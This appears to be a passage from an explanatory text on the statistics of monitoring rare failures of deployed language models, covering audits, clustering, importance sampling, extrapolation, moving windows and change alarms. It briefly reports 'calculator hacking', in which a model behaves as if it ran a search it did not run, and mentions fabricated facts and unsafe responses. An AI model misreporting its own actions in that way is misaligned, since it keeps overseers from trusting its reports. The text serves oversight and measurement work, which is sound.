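The Jeffreys method also gives a usable estimate when the count is zero. The mean of its distribution is (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), which adds half a failure to the count and one to the sample size. Williams and colleagues use this formula when they divide one rate by another, because a zero in the denominator would otherwise make the ratio infinite. The adjustment can have a large effect when counts are small. If one model has no failures and the next has four in a sample of the same size, the formula gives a ninefold increase.

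### When the sample contains no failures

A sample without failures still limits how high the rate can be. If each turn fails with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent turns contain no failures is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Np*).

This chance falls to 5% when *Np* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three. For 100,000 turns without a failure, the limit is 3 per 100,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the table goes up to 3.7 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

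In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic to a replay of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. They calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. They also say their estimates reach down to 0.001%, or one observed failure in 100,000 conversations. But at a true rate of 0.001%, a sample of this size has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If it contains one, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. So 0.001% is the smallest nonzero estimate the sample can produce, and the true rate remains very uncertain.

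The rule of three also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.

### Noticing an unknown failure

These calculations all assume the grader has a rule to apply, but a new model may fail in a way that no rule describes yet. Someone then has to notice the behaviour among hundreds of thousands of turns and recognise it as a distinct type of failure, which probably takes more than one example.

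Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, OpenAI registered a prediction that the traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. To set that rate, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit might miss a type that occurred fewer than 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any type that occurred at or above that rate.

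Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. This is enough even if the types tend to occur together, because the chance of missing at least one can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The threshold is then the lowest rate at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times:

P( Binomial(*N*, threshold) < 10 ) ≤ 0.05 / 10.

For counts this rare, the probability that the sample contains fewer than 10 occurrences depends almost entirely on the expected number. That probability is about 46% when the expected number is 10, which is too high, and falls to 0.5% when the expected number is 20. With *N* at about 700,000, the threshold rate is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, which is about one turn in 35,000.

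Most of the gap between this threshold and the rule of three comes from requiring 10 occurrences. For one type that the audit could recognise from a single example, 700,000 turns would give a threshold of 0.0004%. Allowing for 10 such types raises it to 0.0008%, and requiring 10 occurrences of each raises it to 0.00286%. The assumed number of types matters much less, since allowing for 100 types instead of 10 would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%.

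The calculation depends on the audit finding every type that occurs at least 10 times. Ten turns in 700,000 are easy to overlook, and neither the sample size nor the 5% error budget accounts for that risk. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences and still needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to about 0.0057%.

OpenAI has some evidence that the audit works. In a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, it would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. An audit that finds a behaviour with hundreds of examples might still miss one with ten.

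The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of failure. If the assumptions hold, any new type in the traffic that OpenAI sampled was rarer than 0.00286%. A model that writes a billion responses a day could still produce more than 28,000 such failures daily at a rate below that limit.

A failure with a known rule can be much rarer and still show up. At OpenAI's stated lower limit of one in 200,000 messages, it would appear three or four times in 700,000 turns. That is enough to show that the failure occurs, but the relative standard error of the measured rate would be over 50%.

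### Failures that cluster

The formulas so far assume that graded turns are independent, but turns in one conversation share a user, a subject and earlier text. A user who gets an unsafe response may ask for more of the same, and a model that has invented a source may keep citing it. Several failures from one conversation therefore give less information about the overall rate than the same number from separate conversations.

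Responses can also be correlated without sharing a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends the same prompts to models many times and treats each response as an independent trial. Broadwater warns that shared model state or temporary server conditions may correlate the responses, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

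The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose the grader reads *m* turns from each conversation, each turn has variance σ², and any two turns in a conversation have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures in one conversation is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Independent turns would have only the first term, *m*σ², so the design effect is

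1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If *m* is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing 100,000 turns by 1.9 gives an effective sample size of about 53,000, and the standard error is 38% larger than the simple formula gives. The 1/√*k* rule needs the same correction. A hundred failures count as about 53 independent ones, so the relative error is about 14% instead of 10%.

For a rare failure, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance that one turn in a conversation fails given that another has failed. At an overall rate of 5 per 100,000, even a ρ of 0.1 means that a failure makes each other turn in the same conversation about 2,000 times as likely to fail. Clustering can be stronger still. In the earlier example, where failures came five to a conversation of ten turns, each failing turn had four others among the remaining nine. That makes ρ about 0.44 and the design effect 5, so 100,000 turns give only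 as much precision as 20,000 independent ones.

When conversations differ in length, the long ones contribute more to the design effect. A better value for *m* is the sum of the squared turn counts divided by the total number of turns. For the six conversations of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, this gives 25.5 instead of the ordinary average of 16.7. At a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is then about 3.5 rather than 2.6.

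*m* depends on how many turns per conversation the grader reads, not on how long the conversations are. A developer that samples one turn in 10,000 uniformly will rarely pick two from the same conversation, so the design effect within conversations is close to 1. OpenAI grades only the last turn of a conversation, which also avoids correlation between turns. A developer that grades whole conversations to save on reading costs has to apply the full correction.

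Grading one turn per conversation doesn't remove clustering by user. One person might open hundreds of conversations to test the same trick, and all of them could enter the sample. To detect this, the developer needs to know which conversations belong to the same account. Removing account identifiers, as OpenAI did, protects users but makes this clustering harder to measure. A developer that keeps an anonymous code for each user can draw repeated samples of whole users from its data and see how much the failure rate varies from sample to sample. This gives a standard error without an estimate of ρ.

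### Failures too rare for any window

Some failures are too rare to measure by grading more traffic, even when they happen every day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. A developer would have to grade 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a billion to measure its rate with a relative error of 10%. At 100,000 labels a day, the highest of Pinterest's published budgets, grading a billion conversations would take 27 years. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only one conversation in a million, false flags would outnumber real failures ten to one.

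Weighting the sample towards risky traffic helps if a risk score can pick out the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest this weighting for future versions of their method. Other researchers test the model under conditions that make the failure more common, then calculate or extrapolate how often it would happen under normal conditions.

### Importance sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They modify the model to make harmful responses more likely, sample from the modified version, and correct for the change. This method, importance sampling, uses the same principle as weighted sampling of traffic, but applies the weights to the model's possible responses to one prompt.

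Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model writes response *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the modified model does. If *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *n* responses by the modified model is

(1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model once in five. In the simplest case, every harmful response is 2,000 times as likely from the modified model, so each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 500 responses from the modified model would contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimated failure rate would be (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing any harmful ones.

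In practice, the ratio *p*/*q* varies. If the modified model writes harmful responses that the original would almost never produce, most of the weights are close to zero and an occasional large one dominates the estimate. The modified model therefore has to be less safe than the original but otherwise similar to it. Angell and colleagues make such a model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, which shifts it towards harmful responses. They can adjust the strength of the shift, mix the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), and switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a subset of the prompts to choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.

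Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the estimates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and the researchers report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

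The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses contains one on average, so the rate measured from that sample has a relative error of 100%. The researchers also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no failures. Their results include estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which a direct sample of 10,000 responses could not confirm.

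These are also probabilities for individual prompts, not failure rates in traffic. Small changes in wording can have a large effect. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one in a million chance of a harmful response from Phi-4, but a reworded version had a 19% chance. To estimate a rate for real use, a developer would have to average over prompts drawn from traffic. If most of the risk came from one prompt in a million, the developer would still need to find such prompts, however efficiently it sampled the responses.

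The method needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have. Like ordinary sampling, it also leaves the grader's false positives in the estimate.

### Extrapolation from more common failures

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy without the internal direction associated with refusing. They create a series of intermediate models by mixing the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. They then measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. For example, if successive steps towards the original gave compliance rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the next step should give 0.01%.

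In Pernice and Aranguri's experiments, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line once the rate was below 50%. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well each method could separate prompts that produced a harmful response at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. A method can rank prompts well and still give inaccurate rates. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. An error in its slope has a larger effect the further the line is extrapolated, and because the scale is logarithmic, even a small error can change the estimated rate several times over.

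In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of less severe ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response of over 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those prompts produces over 3,000, and one in ten of those produces over 10,000. The probability of exceeding 10,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts with the most severe results and varies them to generate more like them, which avoids having to search for the rarest event from scratch.

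This approach needs no access to the model beyond its responses. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate the probability of extremely long responses from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But it requires a graded measure of severity, such as response length, and many safety rules have no obvious one. The method also generates its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which are nothing like what real users write. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

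In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour. Even if no test response is harmful, some prompts are more likely than others to produce one, and the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Extreme value theory suggests that, under certain conditions, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor.

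Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a forecast of 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test prompts all looked safe would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to cause a failure one time in ten.

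When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance that at least one response among many would contain particular harmful text, which is closer to what the developer of a deployed model wants to know. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. In most of the misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword because that is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful response.

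The forecasts rely on the ten most dangerous test prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift the line. They also assume that the test prompts and the later traffic come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model or users who bring new kinds of task would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to make them. Extending the line from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean forecasting for a million times as many.

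They also suggest using the method during deployment. A developer could track the highest probability among recent prompts as an early warning, and refit the line as new traffic arrives. The forecasts would then depend less on old test prompts, but the developer would have to generate many responses to each new prompt to estimate probabilities that ordinary monitoring does not measure.

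## Pooling samples over a moving window

A single day's sample usually contains too few failures to show how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails in 50 of every 100,000 turns and its developer grades a uniform sample of 10,000 turns a day. The grader finds five failures on an average day, so the relative standard error of the daily failure rate is about 45%.

The developer can get a steadier figure by combining the samples from the last *W* days. If *n* is the number of turns graded on a day and *K* the number of failures among them, the moving-window estimate is

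Σ *K* / Σ *n*,

where both sums run over the last *W* days. Each day, the newest sample enters the window and the oldest leaves.

The pooled estimate can differ from the average of the daily rates. Suppose a fault limits one day's sample to 1,000 turns, two of which are failures, while the other six days of the week have the usual five failures in 10,000 turns. The daily rates are 50 per 100,000 on six days and 200 on the seventh, and their average is 71. The pooled estimate is 32 failures in 61,000 turns, or 52 per 100,000. The average is higher because it gives the small sample as much weight as each full one.

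*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses the pooled form, which weights each period by its sample size. Pinterest's seven-day average gives each day equal weight, but its daily samples have a fixed size, so the two methods should usually give similar results.

Neither method necessarily gives the failure rate over all the week's traffic. Suppose the model fails 40 times per 100,000 turns on weekdays and 80 times per 100,000 at weekends, when daily traffic is half as heavy. With 10,000 graded turns every day, both methods give 51 per 100,000 on average. The rate over all turns is 47 per 100,000, because each weekend day has fewer turns than a weekday. To estimate that rate, the developer has to weight each day's rate by the day's traffic or grade the same fraction of turns every day.

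### Independent and correlated days

If the daily estimates are independent and each has variance σ², the average of *W* of them has variance σ²/*W* and standard error σ/√*W*. In the example with five failures a day, the standard error is 22 per 100,000 turns for one day, 8.5 for seven days and 4.2 for 28 days.

Correlated days give less precision. For Pinterest's seven-day average, Dobi and colleagues multiply the variance σ²/7 by

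1 + 2 Σ (1 − *j*/7) ρⱼ,

where *j* runs from 1 to 6 and ρⱼ is the correlation between daily estimates *j* days apart. The factor 1 − *j*/7 appears because a week contains six pairs of neighbouring days but only one pair six days apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day. The variance is then 2.4 times as large, and the seven days give about as much precision as three independent ones. If every pair of days has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes 1 + 6ρ, which is the design effect for seven turns from one conversation.

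Drawing separate random samples doesn't normally create this correlation. It comes from conditions that last for several days, and Dobi and colleagues list shifts in the mix of content, policy changes and drift in the grader. A developer needs the correction if it wants to treat the week as typical of the model, because the whole week may have been unusual. If it only wants the average failure rate over the past seven days, the sampling error is enough, because a week of unusually risky requests is part of what it is measuring.

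A standard error that ignores correlation between daily estimates becomes more misleading as samples grow, because extra labels reduce sampling noise but not the real variation in the rate. Suppose the true rate in the example varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000, and its correlation between neighbouring days is 0.8. With 10,000 turns a day, sampling noise hides most of this variation, and the correlation between neighbouring estimates is only 0.13. With 100,000 turns a day, it is 0.53.

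A regular weekly pattern is easier to handle, because a seven-day window always contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so the pattern cancels out. A ten-day window contains between two and four weekend days. If the rate were 40 on weekdays and 80 at weekends, the ten-day estimate would swing between 48 and 56 every week, even with no sampling error and no change in the model. Windows of 7, 14 or 28 days avoid this.

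### The delay after a change

The samples in a window of *W* days are between 0 and *W* − 1 days old, so their average age is (*W* − 1)/2 days. This is three days for a seven-day window and almost two weeks for a 28-day window.

If the failure rate changes suddenly and stays at its new level, then after *t* days the window contains *t* days at the new rate and *W* − *t* days at the old rate. With equal daily samples, the estimate shows on average only *t*/*W* of the change until all the days in the window are at the new rate. The table shows this for the example when the true rate doubles from 50 to 100 per 100,000. The standard errors are for the period before the change.

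| Window | Standard error | Average age of samples | Average estimate after 3 days | Average estimate after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 | 0 days | 100 | 100 |
| 7 days | 8.5 | 3 days | 71 | 100 |
| 14 days | 6.0 | 6.5 days | 61 | 75 |
| 28 days | 4.2 | 13.5 days | 55 | 63 |

A week after the doubling, the 28-day estimate has risen by only a quarter. It still correctly estimates the average rate over those 28 days, but it is far below the current rate. Its narrow confidence interval makes it more misleading to someone who reads it as today's rate.

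An average centred on the day it describes has no such delay, but it needs samples from later days. McGovern (2020) reports in *Spectral Processing of COVID-19 Time-Series Data* that other filters smoothed pandemic data better than the usual seven-day average and removed its delay. Such filters are useful for studying past changes in a failure rate, but they can't remove the delay from today's figure because the later samples aren't available yet.

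### The best window for a steady drift

A long window reduces sampling noise but relies on older data. If the failure rate drifts steadily, there is a window length that balances the two errors. Let θ be the failure rate, *n* the number of turns graded each day and *s* the change in the rate per day. For a rare failure, the variance of the estimate is about θ/(*nW*). The average sample is about *W*/2 days old, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by about *sW*/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

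θ/(*nW*) + *s*²*W*²/4.

The first term falls as the window gets longer and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to *W* is zero:

−θ/(*nW*²) + *s*²*W*/2 = 0,

which gives

*W*³ = 2θ/(*n* *s*²).

In the example, θ is 50 per 100,000 and *n* is 10,000. Suppose the rate rises by 1 per 100,000 each day. Then *W*³ is 2 × 0.0005 / (10,000 × 0.00001²), or 1,000, and the best window is 10 days. With that window, the sampling error is 7.1 per 100,000 and the lag is about 5 per 100,000, which combine to give a typical total error of 8.7 per 100,000.

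The exact window length matters little near the optimum. The typical error is only about 6% larger with a window of 7 or 14 days than with one of 10 days, so a developer could choose either and avoid the weekly swings. But at 28 days, the typical error is 14.6.

The best length depends on only two quantities, the number of failures the grader finds per day and the drift as a proportion of the rate. If *g* is that proportion, the formula becomes

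*W*³ = 2/(*n*θ*g*²).

One window won't suit every type of failure. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.4 traffic had about 50,000 turns a day, with around 161 fabricated facts and about two unsafe responses about self-harm. If both rates drifted by 2% a day (an invented figure), the best windows would be about three days for fabricated facts and 14 days for self-harm.

The best window shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so a developer who grades eight times as many turns should halve the window. The shorter window still contains four times as many turns as before, which halves the standard error.

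### Unknown drift and sudden changes

The formula is hard to use because the developer doesn't know *s*. The developer could estimate it by fitting a straight line to the daily rates, but in the example, with ten days of data, the slope has a standard error of 2.5 per 100,000 a day, more than twice the drift. Reducing that error to 0.5 takes about four weeks of data, and the drift may have changed by then. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that in the extreme case of one sample per period, the error caused by drift can't be estimated from the data.

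Han and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses a window length without knowing the drift. For each length, it calculates an estimate and a margin for sampling noise, then compares the estimate with those from all shorter windows. If two estimates differ by more than their combined margins, it treats the excess as a sign that the longer window contains outdated data. It chooses the length for which this excess plus the noise margin is smallest.

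They prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best window's error. When the rate can change by at most Δ per period and each period has one sample, the length of the best window is proportional to Δ to the power −2/3, which agrees with the cube-root formula. Their algorithm achieves the same order of error without requiring Δ as an input.

For rare failures, though, the margins are very wide. Suppose the rate in the example doubled a week ago. On average, the seven-day estimate would be 100 per 100,000 and the 28-day estimate would be 62.5. At a 95% confidence level, the formulas give margins of about 79 and 27, so the algorithm wouldn't treat the gap of 37.5 as a change. It would use the 28-day window, whose estimate reflects only a quarter of the increase. With 100,000 samples a day, it would shorten the window to about 16 days. A developer could use narrower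 margins, but would lose the guarantee.

The optimal-window formula assumes that old samples become outdated gradually, so sudden changes need a different calculation. After a large jump, the samples from before it are misleading, so the best window starts at the jump. After a small jump, it may be better to keep the older data at first. Two days after the failure rate doubles from 50 to 100 per 100,000, a two-day window has a typical error of 22 per 100,000, compared with 37 for a seven-day window. But two days after a rise from 50 to 60, the typical error is 17 for the two-day window and 11 for the seven-day window.

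### Trends that appear by chance

A moving window produces a smooth curve even when failures occur at random, because consecutive windows share most of their days. If days are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between *W*-day estimates made *k* days apart is (*W* − *k*)/*W*, for *k* up to *W*. With a seven-day window, consecutive estimates share six days and have a correlation of 0.86, which falls to zero for estimates a week apart.

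*The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937) showed that moving sums of random numbers can form waves that look like real cycles. Slutzky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit for each new sum. He plotted part of the result next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked much alike. The digits had no cycles in them, so the waves came from the overlap between sums.

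A failure-rate chart can mislead in the same way. Suppose the seven-day estimate in the example rises steadily from 44 to 59 per 100,000 over a week. The seven new points amount to a single comparison between 31 failures in one week and 41 in the next, even though they look like repeated confirmation of a trend. The difference is 10 failures, with a standard error of about 8.5, so chance could easily explain it.

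An estimate that stays above its usual level for several days is not strong evidence that the true rate has risen, because consecutive seven-day windows share six days of data. If the true rate is constant and today's estimate is above it, tomorrow's will also be above it about 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for windows that share no days. A formal alarm has to allow for this overlap. For a quick check, the developer can compare windows that don't overlap, or plot the daily counts below the moving estimate.

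The daily counts also explain each movement of the curve. With equal daily samples, the change from yesterday's estimate to today's is

(today's rate − the rate *W* days ago) / *W*.

A rise in a seven-day estimate therefore means only that today's sample had more failures than the sample from the same day last week. The estimate may have risen because last week's sample had unusually few failures.

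### Bursts that leave the window

Under the same formula, the estimate can fall sharply on a day when nothing unusual happens. Suppose the grader finds 40 failures in one day instead of the usual five, perhaps because a group of users shared a trick for getting unsafe responses. The seven-day estimate jumps from 50 to 100 per 100,000 and stays there for a week, even if every later day is normal. When the day with 40 failures leaves the window, the estimate drops back to 50.

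Financial analysts encounter this problem when they measure how much prices vary. *Estimation of Historical volatility and Allocation strategies using Variance Swaps* (2022) describes how a one-month estimate stays high for a month after a single spike and then collapses. A study of Greek electricity prices, *Modeling the stylized facts of wholesale system marginal price (SMP)* (2014), calls such effects "ghost features". They arise because every day in the window has full weight and earlier days have none.

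A developer could credit the drop to the wrong cause. If it released a new filter on the sixth day after the burst, the estimate would halve the next day whether or not the filter worked. A longer window doesn't solve the problem. In a 28-day window, the same burst would raise the estimate only to 62.5, but the rise would last four weeks, and few people might remember the burst by the time it ended.

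### Exponential weights

Exponential weighting lets old samples fade instead of dropping them all at once. Each day's new estimate is

α × today's rate + (1 − α) × yesterday's estimate,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Today's sample has a weight of α, yesterday's has α(1 − α), and each earlier day's weight is smaller by the same factor.

Movellan, in *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing*, shows that this has the same variance as an ordinary window of *W* days if

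α = 2/(*W* + 1).

The average age of the data is (1 − α)/α days, which for this value of α equals (*W* − 1)/2, the same as for the ordinary window. An α of 0.25 therefore matches a seven-day window in both variance and average age. Despite this match, the two methods respond differently to a sudden change:

| Days after the change | Share shown by a 7-day window | Share shown with α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
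| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 43% | 58% |
| 7 | 100% | 87% |
| 14 | 100% | 98% |

Exponential weighting shows more of the change in the first few days but takes longer to show all of it. After the burst of 40 failures, the exponential estimate would jump to 138 per 100,000, compared with 100 for the ordinary window, and then decline smoothly to 62 a week later.

However, an exponential estimate doesn't cancel out a weekly pattern. If the rate is 40 on weekdays and 80 at weekends, an estimate with an α of 0.25 rises to about 60 every Sunday and falls to about 45 every Friday, while a seven-day window stays at 51. The developer would have to adjust for the day of the week first.

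Exponential estimates are also harder to explain, since they don't correspond to a simple count such as 35 failures in 70,000 turns. Samples from before a release never leave the estimate completely, which makes it harder to say which model version the estimate describes. When daily sample sizes differ, the developer should add up the weighted failures and the weighted graded turns separately, then divide the first total by the second, so that a small sample doesn't count as much as a full one.

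### Windows that shorten when the data change

An adaptive window grows while the failure rate seems stable and shortens when it appears to have changed. The best-known method is ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that ADWIN adds each new observation to the window, then tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part.

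This works well for sudden changes, because the window can grow long during stable periods without mixing in much old data after a jump. The threshold has to be high, because testing so many splits makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. Suppose the developer in the example has 28 days of data at the old rate and requires a difference of four standard errors, a simpler rule than ADWIN's own. If the rate doubles, the difference will typically reach that threshold after about five days. If the rate rises from 50 to 60, the difference will typically never reach it, because 28 days at the old rate contain too few failures for a precise comparison. The window would keep growing, and after another 28 days the estimate would be 55 rather than 60.

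A cut also makes the estimate less precise. In the doubling case, the window shrinks from 33 days to five days with about 50 failures, and the standard error rises to 14 per 100,000. The new estimate tends to exaggerate the change, because ADWIN is most likely to cut when chance has widened the difference between the two parts. A chart of an adaptive window should therefore show the window's current length and the estimate's confidence interval.

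### Short and long windows together

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting changes in data streams, notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. A developer can chart the failure rate over both a large and a small window to help detect both kinds of change.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar trade-off, although its windows held training data for a model that detects anomalies. After the data changed, the model with a window of 2,000 samples adapted more slowly than the one with 100 but eventually performed better. The researchers then combined models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 samples.

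For a failure rate, a 7-day and a 28-day estimate make a useful pair. When they agree, the 28-day one gives the more precise level. When they differ, the gap has a standard error of its own. The 7-day window is part of the 28-day one, so if days are independent, the variance of the gap is

σ²/7 − σ²/28.

In the example, this gives a standard error of 7.3 per 100,000, so a gap of more than about 15 would be unusual if the rate were constant. A week after the rate doubles, the average gap is 37.5, well above 15, but a week after it rises from 50 to 60, the average gap is only 7.5.

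The gap closes again once the 28-day window has filled with samples taken at the new failure rate. Someone who looked only at the gap might think the problem had gone away, even though the model was still failing twice as often as before.

### Windows that close after a fixed number of failures

The developer can also end each window after a set number of failures rather than a set number of days. For example, it might grade turns until it has found 25 failures, publish an estimate, and then start a new window. Each estimate has a relative standard error of about 20%, whatever the failure rate. The windows don't overlap, so the estimates are independent if the turns are.

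In the example, a window takes five days to close. If the failure rate doubles, later windows take two and a half days, so estimates arrive sooner when the model gets worse. If the rate falls to 5 per 100,000, a window takes 50 days, so the developer waits longer for a precise estimate of the improvement.

Stopping at a failure also makes the simple estimate, 25/*N*, about 4% too high on average, where *N* is the number of turns graded. Using 24/(*N* − 1) corrects this bias.

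If the developer fixes the problem completely, the window never closes. While it is open, the developer can report how many turns it has graded and the highest failure rate consistent with the failures found so far. For example, if it grades 10,000 turns a day for two weeks and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit of about 2 failures per 100,000 turns for that period.

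## Deciding that the failure rate has changed

The estimated failure rate changes every day, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which changes to act on. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) defines an alarm as the first time a statistic calculated from the results so far passes a threshold. Xie argues that developers should run such alarms on deployed language models, but reports no experiments.

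An alarm rule can go wrong in three ways. A false alarm goes off when the true failure rate hasn't changed. A missed change is a real change that sets off no alarm within a stated time. A long detection delay means that a lot of time passes between a real change and its alarm.

The invented model from the last section fails in 50 of every 100,000 turns, and its developer grades 10,000 turns a day, so a week's sample contains 35 failures on average. If the failure rate rises by half, the weekly average rises to 52.5. The table shows how three alarm rules would perform on samples taken entirely before or entirely after the rise.

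| Days of samples | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45 failures | 6% | 13% |
| 7 | 50 failures | 1% | 35% |
| 14 | 86 failures | 4% | 3% |

With one week of samples, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Waiting for a second week of samples can reduce both errors, but the developer learns of a change a week later. Reducing false alarms, missed changes and the delay together requires grading more turns per day.

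Even a large change in the failure rate can go unnoticed in a small sample. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven patients, each with a 1.25% chance of an adverse event. About 92% of groups this size would have no adverse events, and 84% would still have none if the odds of an event doubled.

### Comparing two windows

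Suppose the developer grades *N* turns in each of two separate windows, and the true failure rates are *p*₀ in the first and *p*₁ in the second. For rare failures, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about

√( (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / *N* ).

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power of the test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. So

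*p*₁ − *p*₀ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / *N* ),

which gives

*N* = 7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

For a doubling from 5 to 10 per 100,000, *N* is about 470,000 turns in each window. At 50,000 turns a day, each window takes more than nine days. Smaller changes take far longer:

| Rise from 5 per 100,000 | Expected failures in first window | Turns per window | Days per window |
|---|---|---|---|
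| 100% | 24 | 470,000 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 78 | 1.6 million | 31 |
| 20% | 430 | 8.6 million | 173 |
| 10% | 1,650 | 33 million | 660 |

The second column applies to any rare failure. OpenAI's 700,000 turns from GPT-5.4 contained about 26 unsafe responses about self-harm, so a second sample of that size would be just large enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate, but would usually miss a 50% increase.

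A developer who cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which needs about 370,000 turns per window to detect the doubling. If a long, stable history has already established the old rate almost exactly, the new window needs only about 200,000 turns, or four days. Clustered failures increase the number of turns needed, so the developer has to multiply *N* by the design effect.

### Pinterest's smallest detectable change

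The same reasoning can run backwards, from a fixed number of labels to the smallest change they can reveal. Pinterest compares one seven-day average with another. If daily estimates are independent and have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/7. The smallest change that the comparison detects with 80% power is therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ.

Dobi and colleagues also express the smallest detectable change as a share of the usual rate. This share is about 0.76 × *h*/θ, where *h* is half the width of the daily 95% interval and θ is the usual rate.

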